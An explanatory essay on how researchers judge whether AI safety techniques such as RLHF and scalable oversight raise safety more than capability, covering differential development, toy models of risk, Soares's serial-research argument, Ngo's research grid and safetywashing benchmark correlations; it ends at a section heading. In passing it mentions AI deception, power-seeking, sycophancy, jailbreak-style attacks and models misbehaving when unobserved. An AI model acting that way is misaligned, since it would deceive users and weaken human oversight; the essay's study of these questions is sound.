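# Judging whether an AI safety technique helps safety more than capability

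## The question and the techniques it is asked about

AI safety researchers try to reduce the harm that AI could do, from the errors and misuse of present systems to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Some of their methods also make AI models better at ordinary tasks. If the danger lies mainly in very capable models, a method that makes today's model safer may also lead to a more dangerous one sooner. Researchers disagree about which methods lower risk on balance, and they have proposed several tests to judge this.

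Training a chatbot on human feedback is a simple example of the difficulty, because it can improve safety and capability together. Suppose a company shows people pairs of chatbot answers, then trains the chatbot to give more answers like the ones they preferred. The raters chose a refusal when the request was for a poison recipe, and a working program over one that crashed when the request was for code. Training on both kinds of choice makes the chatbot less harmful and more useful. The researchers who designed the method may have cared only about reducing harm, but they have also given their employer a better product and perhaps given its competitors an idea. Calling the work "safety research" describes why they did it but doesn't establish its effect on risk.

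### Differential technological development

The general idea behind the tests is older than chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named it differential technological development: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. (Later papers often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the term is already there in 2002.)

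Bostrom's reasoning began with pessimism about bans. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed even if governments ban it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for destructive nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves, because a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to be developed ahead of biological weapons, and defences against nanobots to be in place before many powers could build them. He counted a development that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it.

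He applied the idea to AI by including superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to develop sooner. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanobots and the defences against them, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make matters worse. He also wonders how far such judgements depend on whatever people worry about at the time, since around 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI. Yet he finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to defend itself against other technologies.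 The same line of work can therefore count as reducing risk or raising it, depending on which danger one puts first.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, philanthropists and companies that fund research. They advise funders to treat technologies as a portfolio and change their relative timing so that the ones that reduce risk come earlier. This takes some ability to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they find that people sometimes have both.

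In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology. A risk-increasing technology does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology reduces the danger without changing the risky technology, and a substitute technology gives similar benefits with less risk. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, gives everyday examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Carbon capture is a safety technology for fossil-fuel power stations, as are the coded locks introduced in the 1960s to prevent misuse of nuclear weapons. He counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they don't change the car's basic technology. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels.

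Most of the techniques in dispute would be safety technologies under this scheme, since they change the AI model itself. Sandberg applies the principle directly to them, arguing that if powerful AI arrived before anyone had a method of ensuring its safety, disaster would be likely, so progress on safety methods should outpace progress on capability. Unlike carbon capture, which doesn't make a power station generate more electricity, training a chatbot on human feedback also makes it better at what people bought it for. Such training therefore belongs in two of the four categories, as a safety technology and as an improvement to the technology that carries the risk. This overlap is a difficulty for the approach, which Sandberg writes works best where a technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often both good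 and bad.

The difficulty also arises outside AI. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country protected by this seemingly defensive technology would be more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen comes close to giving up on the category for long-range forecasts, but settles for caution. He says people should regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work really reduces risk, and should get independent opinions from different sources.

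### Capability, safety and alignment

General capability is how well a model performs ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning and action, whatever it is used for. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines it as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and the ability to make a sequence of decisions in typical environments. The definition specifies "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, a machine learning result that no method beats any other when averaged over every task that can be defined mathematically. "General" therefore has to mean general across the kinds of tasks that people actually set.

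Safety is how unlikely a system is to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or in pursuit of its own aims. Alignment is narrower, and means that a system has the aims its designers or users want it to have. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat alignment as one of four areas of safety research. The other three are robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations; monitoring, which helps people notice hazards such as hidden behaviour in a model; and what they call systemic safety, which deals with the institutions and pressures around the technology. A company could therefore make its AI safer without making it better aligned, for instance by improving its monitoring.

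How much alignment overlaps with capability depends on how one defines alignment. Some people define it as getting a system to do what its user intends. By that definition, a chess program that wins more often is better aligned, because its user intended it to win, and a faster chip that lets the program search more moves contributes to alignment. Others say that a system is aligned when it is *trying* to do what its designers intended it to try to do. A weak chess program can meet that standard as well as a strong one, and the faster chip no longer counts as a contribution. This narrower definition separates alignment from capability in principle, but it is harder to apply in experiments, where researchers mostly see what a system does and have to infer what it was trying to do.

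Greater capability can make a model safer or more dangerous. A more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes, but it may also do more damage if someone uses it for bad ends. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but that their stronger reasoning might also make them better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and they see no reason why an AI should be different.

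In practice, improving a model's capability often improves its safety too, and vice versa. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent that better understands how the world works is more capable, and it may also be less likely to cause unintended side effects.

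Work with a safety goal can also raise general capability as a side effect, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capability externality. Their main example is modelling user preferences. Search engines, advertising systems and translation programs have long used preference data to work better, and language-model developers collect preferences over tasks like summarising, answering questions and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns their preferences over such tasks may become generally more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather researchers modelled lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, because they expect this to raise capability less.

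Truthfulness, another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples, is useful because it combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs. Calibration means being confident to the right degree, so that claims the model considers 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. Honesty means reporting what it believes. More accuracy is plainly more capability, but a model could become better calibrated or more honest without knowing more. They recommend working on calibration and honesty to researchers who want a clear effect on safety.

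Companies that build AI models tend to stress the connection between safety and capability. OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, calls it "a false dichotomy" to talk about the two separately, and adds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), does separate them, but in an unusual way. It puts research that makes models generally better at any sort of task under "capabilities", methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless under "alignment capabilities", and work on checking whether those methods succeed under "alignment science". It acknowledges that methods in the second group often have economic value. It also reports that people in AI safety still argue over whether the best known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, "really" was safety research. Anthropic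 thinks it was. Both companies sell the models in question, so their arguments should be read with some care, but not dismissed for that reason.

### Four techniques

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method in the chatbot example above. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developers then train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

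RLHF relies on people who can tell a good output from a bad one, which they may be unable to do when the output is a long proof or a large computer program. Scalable oversight methods try to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, often a person, and the judge's verdict is the training signal. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can pick the right answer to a question they could not have answered alone.

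In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines the replies into an answer. Developers train the model to imitate what the person and the copies produced together. The person then tackles harder questions with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization take it as given that the supervisor is less capable than the model. They train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones, and test whether it ends up performing better than the supervisor. In experiments, a small model can stand in for the people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

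All four techniques are ways to improve a model's behaviour when good supervision is scarce or expensive, which even a company with no interest in safety might want.

### Five tests

Some of the tests concern the technique itself and others the world around it, so a technique can do well on one test and badly on another.

1. Correlation with general capability: across many models, does the safety score simply rise as general capability rises?
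2. Scaling: does the problem that the technique addresses get worse, persist or disappear as models improve?
3. Commercial usefulness: does the technique make AI products more useful, so that companies would pay for it even if they cared nothing for safety?
4. The counterfactual: what would other people have done, and how soon, if the researchers had left the work alone?
5. The overhang argument: could an earlier gain in capability lower risk, because it uses up hardware, methods or model ability that would otherwise accumulate and later turn into capability all at once?

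## What it means for a technique to favour safety over capability

Each of these tests depends on a definition of favouring safety, and researchers use at least four. A technique might count as favouring safety if it leaves general capability unchanged, if it raises safety more than it raises capability, if it makes AI safer than it would have become without the technique, or if it lowers the total risk from AI once all its effects are counted. People who agree about what a technique does can therefore still disagree about whether it favours safety.

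### Four standards

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the difficulty with three imaginary models. A researcher has model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Models B and C both score better, but B has the same general capability as A, while C is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B. They don't regard capability as bad in itself, and they expect humanity to need more of it eventually. But capability has mixed effects on safety, so C's overall effect is less clear than B's, and C may improve the metric without making anyone safer.

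All four standards appear in a single passage of the advice they then give. Invented scores for three models help to distinguish the standards. Model A scores 50 for capability and 50 for safety, model B scores 50 and 60, and model C scores 60 and 60.

The strictest standard is that a technique must have no capability externality, which B meets and C doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest this standard for researchers who want to be especially cautious. They then don't have to decide how much safety would justify a given gain in capability, though they still have to measure the externality, which is a separate problem.

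The passage also recommends improving the balance between safety and capability, or "so to speak" the ratio of safety to capability. This ratio is 1 for model A, 1.2 for B and 1 again for C. A model D that scored 60 for capability and 75 for safety would have a ratio of 1.25, so it would beat B by this standard but fail the strict one. The "so to speak" is needed because the two scores have no common unit. If the safety test subtracted 40 from every score, A would score 10 for safety and C would score 20. Their ratios would then be 0.2 and 0.33, and C would seem to have improved the balance although neither model had changed.

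A third standard, differential safety progress, is that research should improve safety by more than the default course of AI development would have. Applying it requires an estimate of that default. Suppose that among ordinary models, every 10 extra points of capability come with 15 extra points of safety, so that an ordinary model with a capability of 60 scores 65 for safety. If a new method produces a model that scores 60 for capability and 62 for safety, that model has a better ratio than model A but is less safe than an ordinary model of the same capability.

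The default also includes what other people will do. In *Alignment and capabilities*, an online forum discussion, one contributor argues that people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe shouldn't work on problems that will almost certainly get solved without them. These include straightforward problems that plenty of people are already succeeding at, and problems that developers must solve before they can build powerful AI at all. One problem in neither group, the contributor says, is how to choose rewards that make an AI honest, cooperative and kind, because an AI without those traits could still be very profitable, just as a person without compassion can be very competent. Another contributor accepts this standard but doubts that the problem is so neglected, since the leading companies seem to be trying hard to make their models honest and cooperative.

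Finally, Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to show that their work reduces total risk. This is the standard people ultimately care about, and the hardest to apply. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, lists some of the things one would have to know to apply it: how hard safety is, whether it comes in degrees or is all or nothing, how much risk the people deploying AI will accept, and how harmful it is to speed up capability.

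Some researchers object to Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice on the grounds that they must advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can already be studied, and that enough people work on capability for safety researchers to wait for others to build better models and then use them. Other researchers say that their own organisation has the best motives and should therefore race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably hold a large lead over the whole field, and add that even a secure lead might reduce risk less than putting the same resources into safety.

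The last objection is that safety work may give people false confidence and lead them to deploy models sooner. Their answer to this one is weaker. They note that many companies (in 2022) had no credible safety effort to be falsely confident about, and advise the field to watch for the problem later. They therefore concede that false confidence can speed up deployment. Model B is no more capable than A, but if its better safety score persuades a company to release it a year earlier or give it more power, B could raise total risk even though it meets the strictest of the other standards.

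### When the standards disagree

A toy model shows how far apart the standards can be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the field produces *r* units of safety work a year. A new technique adds *a* units, but its capability externality brings dangerous AI forward by *d* years. The field loses the work it would have done in those years, which is *r* × *d* units. Its readiness on the day that dangerous AI arrives therefore changes by

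*a* − *r·d*

With *r* = 100, *a* = 30 and *d* = 0.1, the technique adds 30 units and loses 10 (*r* × *d*), for a net gain of 20. It fails the strict standard because it has a capability externality, but it is well worth having when measured by readiness. It would still increase readiness at any *d* below 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

A small filter, by comparison, has no effect on capability, so it meets the strict standard, but it adds only 5 units of readiness. A monitoring tool adds 3 units and loses 0.005 years. Its ratio of 600 units per year lost is better than the first technique's 300, but its net gain is only 2.5 units. A funder using the strict standard would choose the filter, and one using the ratio would prefer the monitor to the first technique, even though the first technique improves readiness more than the other two combined.

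The loss term, *r·d*, has support outside the toy model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time with AI at each level of capability, so they make less progress before the next level arrives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do.) It adds that competition draws people and AI labour away from safety research. In the toy model, that would lower *r* as well as raise *d*.

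The size of *r* matters most near the end of the period, because that is where a technique removes time. If the field were producing 400 units a year by then, the technique that gained 20 units would instead lose 10. Output could rise that much if better AI models make safety researchers more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that today's models have already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Both *a* and *d* include only what would not have happened without the technique. If someone else would have added 25 of the technique's 30 units anyway, only 5 belong in *a*. Much of the argument over counterfactuals is about how to estimate *d*.

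Readiness also differs from risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates state risk, which builds up while AI stays at a given level of capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability however quickly it happens. Safety research lowers both from then on. Slower development gives researchers more time before each new level, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risk of the present one. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), whether delay lowers risk depends on which effect is larger. A technique that speeds up development leaves less time for research but also shortens the exposure.

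The baseline in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* implies that losing a month of safety research makes every later hazard about 9% higher. Suppose a technique speeds up progress and so removes one month in which the chance of catastrophe would have been 1%. If the risk after that month was 20%, the lost research raises it to about 21.6%, an increase larger than the one percentage point saved. If the later risk was 10%, it rises to just under 10.9%, so going faster slightly reduces the total risk. These figures leave out whatever the technique itself adds to safety.

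These calculations help show what the answer depends on, but they can't yet settle a real case. The 9% comes from fitting the model to somebody's judgement of the risk, and the baseline assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Until somebody does, we have to use the other three standards as rough substitutes for the one about total risk.

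### Serial and parallel research

The toy model treats all safety work as interchangeable. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a common defence of dual-use research rests on this mistake. In *A note about differential technological development*, he argues against researchers who admit that their work advances capability but say it advances alignment more. He has elsewhere heard this claim expressed as two units of alignment for one of capability. He thinks most such research does more harm than good.

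His argument is about time. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four strands that each take 25 years however many people work on them, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A technique that brings AGI forward by two years leaves 24, which is too short to finish the four strands, even if the technique completes all 900 person-years of parallel work immediately.

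The formula from the toy model doesn't account for this. Spread over 25 years, 1,000 person-years is 40 a year, so the formula would give the technique a large gain of 900 − 40 × 2 = 820, even though the project fails.

The strength of the example depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If it were 40 years away, the strands would be finished despite the two-year loss, and if it were 20 years away, they would be unfinished even without the loss. The loss is decisive only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought it equally likely to arrive in any of the next fifty years would give that a 4% chance, or 0.2% for a technique that took away only a tenth of a year. Uncertainty about how long the strands take would spread the risk over more arrival dates without removing it. So the argument adds a harm that the simple formula leaves out, but it is a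 reason to reject a technique outright only for someone who is confident that the deadline is very close to the minimum time required.

The argument also assumes that serial work exists and is the bottleneck. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* lists three assumptions, each of which could be false independently of the others: the hardest parts of alignment are theoretical, these parts are critical to getting alignment right, and serial work is what holds them up.

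Soares draws his evidence from the history of science. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, could have emerged without a researcher spending years alone rebuilding the basic ideas. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and it can take a new generation, trained in the old framework but not attached to it, to find better ones. If alignment needs three such generations, many new researchers joining in the final five years won't be enough. He places theoretical work on minds and optimisation at the serial end, and the study of how present models behave towards the parallel end, since many people can observe models at once.

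Commenters on the post point out that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which may be unusually serial. Engineering often goes faster with more people, as technological progress in wartime suggests. The reply is that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows, even in principle, what a solution would involve. Large numbers of engineers could help once someone has worked that out.

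A different answer is that people may not need a complete theory. They might need only a practical craft of alignment that is good enough for the next generation of models, and could then use those models to help extend the craft to the generation after. One commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity". It requires that capability rise gradually and that developers not build systems they don't yet know how to align. Neither is assured, but if both held, work that would take people 25 years of thought might be done much sooner.

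Automation could shorten serial research in another way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that, besides adding more simulated researchers in parallel, automation could make each AI system more intelligent and let it develop better judgement about what to work on much faster than people do. If so, a strand that takes a human generation might take AI a few years. But the same limits on parallel work would apply to capability research, and if they were tight enough, they would prevent the runaway growth that makes the deadline so alarming. A commenter on Soares's post points out that if building AGI also has serial parts, a technique that speeds up only the parallel parts may hardly bring AGI forward.

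Some alignment research is probably serial, since most fields have some serial work. The claim that serial work is the bottleneck rests on a few famous examples and a judgement about how far the field has to go. One commenter asks Soares for numbers, suspecting that effects on timelines are often smaller than, say, effects on the attitudes of the people who will develop AI. Even so, Soares's objection rules out any simple two-for-one rule. Before accepting the trade, one would need to know which kind of alignment work the technique provides and whether that kind is in short supply.

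### Harmless but useless work

A project can meet the strict standard by having no effect on anything, since it then has no capability externalities. The ratio has the same defect in a worse form, because a project that adds a tiny amount of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio of safety gain to capability gain.

Comparing the sizes of a technique's safety and capability effects ignores how easily someone else could have produced each. One critic likens this mistake to confusing absolute with comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because he can replace her at the keyboard but not in the operating theatre. Similarly, other developers would soon have made most capability advances anyway, whereas few people would have done the safety research. A safety technique with a large capability effect may therefore be a better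 choice than one that has no capability effect but helps nobody, if a rival would have made the same capability advance within a month.

The critic fears that the field will drift towards safe but minor topics, such as bias and disinformation, and towards methods that work only on present architectures. The critic thinks a serious solution will probably require imagining more powerful designs and learning something deep about intelligence. Some researchers already feel this pressure. One says he can't explain his alignment plans convincingly without describing the AI designs they are meant for, so he keeps both largely private, which leaves him with few people to find his mistakes.

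This is a fair complaint against the strict standard or the ratio used alone. It is less fair to Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also ask researchers to show a measured improvement in safety and to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They define importance as how much risk would fall if the work made substantial progress. In the toy model, *a* can be close to zero, and then no value of *d* makes the technique worth much.

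Calling research on bias or disinformation useless also assumes that one particular danger is the one that counts.

### More than one risk

AI poses several dangers, and a technique can reduce one while increasing another. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list eight speculative hazards: weaponisation, human dependence on machines, the decay of public knowledge, badly specified goals, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, unexpected abilities, deception and power-seeking. Treating safety as a single quantity, as this section has so far, requires some way of combining them all.

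Scalable oversight, for example, aims to give AI more accurate feedback, which makes it less likely to learn the wrong objective from its supervisors' mistakes. More accurate feedback also makes AI more useful commercially, which may bring misuse and arms races closer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new oversight method cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI from 10% to 7%, and raises the chance of one caused by misuse from 4% to 6%. The sum of the two risks falls from 14% to 13%. Another person might agree that the method cuts misalignment risk by 30%, and agree about misuse, but think the misalignment risk was only 2% to begin with. By their estimate, that risk would fall to 1.4% and the sum would rise from 6% to 7.4%.

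Reporting a technique's effect on each risk separately would at least show where the effects differ, and it would prevent a good score on one risk from being taken as a good score on all of them. Someone would still have to decide how likely each risk is before reaching an overall verdict.

### Judging research by its traits

Richard Ngo draws a more radical conclusion in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He thinks that alignment and capability are useful for describing AI systems, but that sorting research by its effect on these two properties has three problems.

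The effects of the best research are especially hard to foresee. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and eventually found laws that govern objects on earth, and work on neural networks may spread in the same way. Tools for inspecting a model's internals can also help developers get more capable behaviour out of it, and oversight methods that catch misbehaviour may also produce better training data. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely hard, such as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has defended that work. Most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance in some narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research and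 thinks that ignoring it has made counts of "alignment" and "capabilities" researchers very misleading.

Ngo proposes judging research by two traits that are visible without forecasting its effects. One is attention to the worst case. Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance, but the misbehaviour that alignment researchers worry about may be very rare, and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. In principle any careful programmer could build secure software, but in practice it takes different skills and tends not to happen unless some team makes it a priority.

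The other trait is a scientific interest in cognition. Engineers mainly want a system to work, whereas scientists want to understand why it does. Understanding alone is too broad a criterion, since a better theory of training algorithms will mostly help people build better ones. So Ngo narrows it to research on what happens inside models. He likens machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied only what people and animals did. Psychologists later found that they needed to study thought as well, and he expects AI researchers will too, because one can't infer a system's motives from its behaviour.

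Combining the two traits gives a grid, with Ngo's own examples in it:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling up models | RLHF | Robustness to attack |
| **Science of behaviour** | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do |
| **Science of cognition** | Finding human concepts inside models | Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model computes its answers | Agent foundations: the theory of systems with goals |

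In Ngo's table, research near the bottom right counts as alignment research and research near the top left as capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. RLHF and scalable oversight both fall in the middle column, which fits their mixed reputation. Ngo admits the exact placement is subjective.

The grid is easier to use than a forecast of total risk, and it doesn't penalise a project merely because the results might help someone build a better product. But a project can have both traits and still speed up dangerous AI or achieve nothing, so we still have to consider its effects. Agent foundations is Ngo's own example of worst-case science, yet MIRI kept some of its work in that field secret because it thought the results might advance capability.

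A reviewer of Ngo's post accepts the general direction but would change the axes. The reviewer would ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism, since research on a model's internals can still be shallow, for instance if it finds only that adjusting a setting improves performance. The reviewer would also ask whether a method is safe to rely on when even one failure would be unacceptable, instead of asking about worst cases. Two further criteria are precise, preferably mathematical, claims and research on the human side of alignment, since people are often confused about their own preferences. The reviewer argues that work that lacks these traits is often enough to advance capability but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. The choice of traits therefore again depends on a claim about effects.

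## Whether safety scores rise with general capability

Researchers can measure some of a technique's effects with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks measure safety and others measure capability. But if a safety score mostly reflects how capable a model is, a company can raise it by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give this practice that name and measure how many safety benchmarks allow it. For each benchmark, they calculate the capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation across many models between the safety score and a general capability score.

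### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation begins with a table of capability scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering school and medical knowledge, mathematics, logic and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

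They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call the weights the first principal component. If *b*₁ to *b*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, whose squares add up to 1, then

capability score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

An average model scores about 0. The highest score was 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest was −7.56, for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. The scores rank these models but have no meaning outside this set.

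This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table for chat models, and 78.3% for 27 base models, which are pretrained but not trained as chatbots. It captured this much because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 67.5%. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%, of the variation. The 70.8% is therefore another measure of how closely the benchmarks agree, not separate evidence that general capability exists.

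The last step is to rank the models twice, by capability score and by a safety benchmark, with the safety scores turned round where necessary so that higher means safer. Spearman's rank correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

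As a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26. The results were mostly similar. They also looked at how steeply a safety score rises with capability, because ranks don't show how much the models differ.

The paper judged high correlations against 67.5%, the average correlation between capability benchmarks, and treated anything below 40% as low. It also mentions that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 67.5% yardstick is a little harsh on safety benchmarks, because it comes from comparing single tests with each other, while the capability score averages out the quirks of 12 tests. Those 12 benchmarks correlate with the capability score at 83% on average, partly because each is included in it. But one of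 them, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, correlates at only 61.5%, which is below the yardstick even though MATH clearly measures capability.

### Results for the models of 2024

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
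|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as rated by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer in blind comparisons | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests despite an added string of text designed to defeat the refusal | −28.4% |
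| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer back to them | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Two question sets that researchers use in scalable oversight experiments, GPQA and QuALITY, also had high correlations.

These figures are dated, because they come from openly available models released in 2024 or earlier. When the researchers added GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, it scored clearly above all of them. The researchers were also judging some of their own work, since Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, helped to create both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. They still found ETHICS to be among the clearest capability benchmarks in the table, which counts in their favour.

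A benchmark whose scores have a strong negative correlation with capability still depends on capability. WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model scores well by getting the answers wrong. A company could therefore improve its score by training a worse model, though not by training a more capable one.

A benchmark's subject poorly predicted its correlation with general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions that invite stereotyped answers. The correlation is −37.3% on the half of the questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and 76.8% on the half where careful reading is enough. BBQ includes the second half only for comparison, but Google reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Correlations also differ among robustness tests. Collections of difficult examples gathered in advance, such as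 ANLI for text and ImageNet-A for pictures, had correlations of 81.5% and 97.9%, while attacks calculated using a model's internal workings had negative correlations.

For TruthfulQA, even the marking scheme affects the correlation with general capability. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge marked them only for truthfulness, the correlation was 32.8%. When answers also had to be informative, it was 72.9%. A model can be truthful by saying "I have no comment", which takes no knowledge.

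Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than scores on tests of how a model tends to behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability. They scorn verbal arguments about which research areas are separate from capability. For most areas, they print arguments on both sides, then give the correlation. The paired arguments show that people can argue plausibly for either answer, but a stronger test would have been to ask researchers to predict the correlations beforehand and count how often they were right.

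### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration shows most clearly how a safety metric can become a capability metric. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They correlated each metric with the models' accuracy on the same exam instead of with the capability score. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

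The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. In its simplest form it considers only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence *c*, and suppose it gets a fraction *p* of them right. A right answer contributes (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one *c*², so the average is

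*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The second, called the refinement term, doesn't contain *c*, so adjusting the model's confidence on those questions can't change it. It shrinks as *p* approaches 1. The RMS calibration error averages only the first term over all levels of confidence and takes the square root.

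Suppose one model is 60% confident on every question and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 (calibration) + 0.24 (refinement) = 0.24. A second model is 90% confident on every question and right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, but it has a better Brier score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Its ten percentage points of overconfidence added only 0.01 to its score, while its higher accuracy lowered the refinement term by 0.08. When models differ greatly in accuracy, their ranking therefore depends mostly on the refinement term.

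The Brier score is a reasonable measure if the model stays the same. Suppose the first model had originally been 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, for a score of 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. Correcting its confidence to 60% lowers the score to 0.24, and the whole improvement is in calibration because the accuracy hasn't changed.

The RMS figure varies more than the single 20.1% suggests. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the correlation was 47.9%, which is above the 40% line. After the researchers adjusted how spread out the models' probabilities were, it fell to −7.0% on PIQA and −8.2% on MMLU. The correlation for the Brier score never fell below 83% for chat models, so it was still much higher than for RMS. But a low correlation doesn't make a metric good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence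 has perfect calibration, even though its answers are unreliable.

### How stable the correlations are
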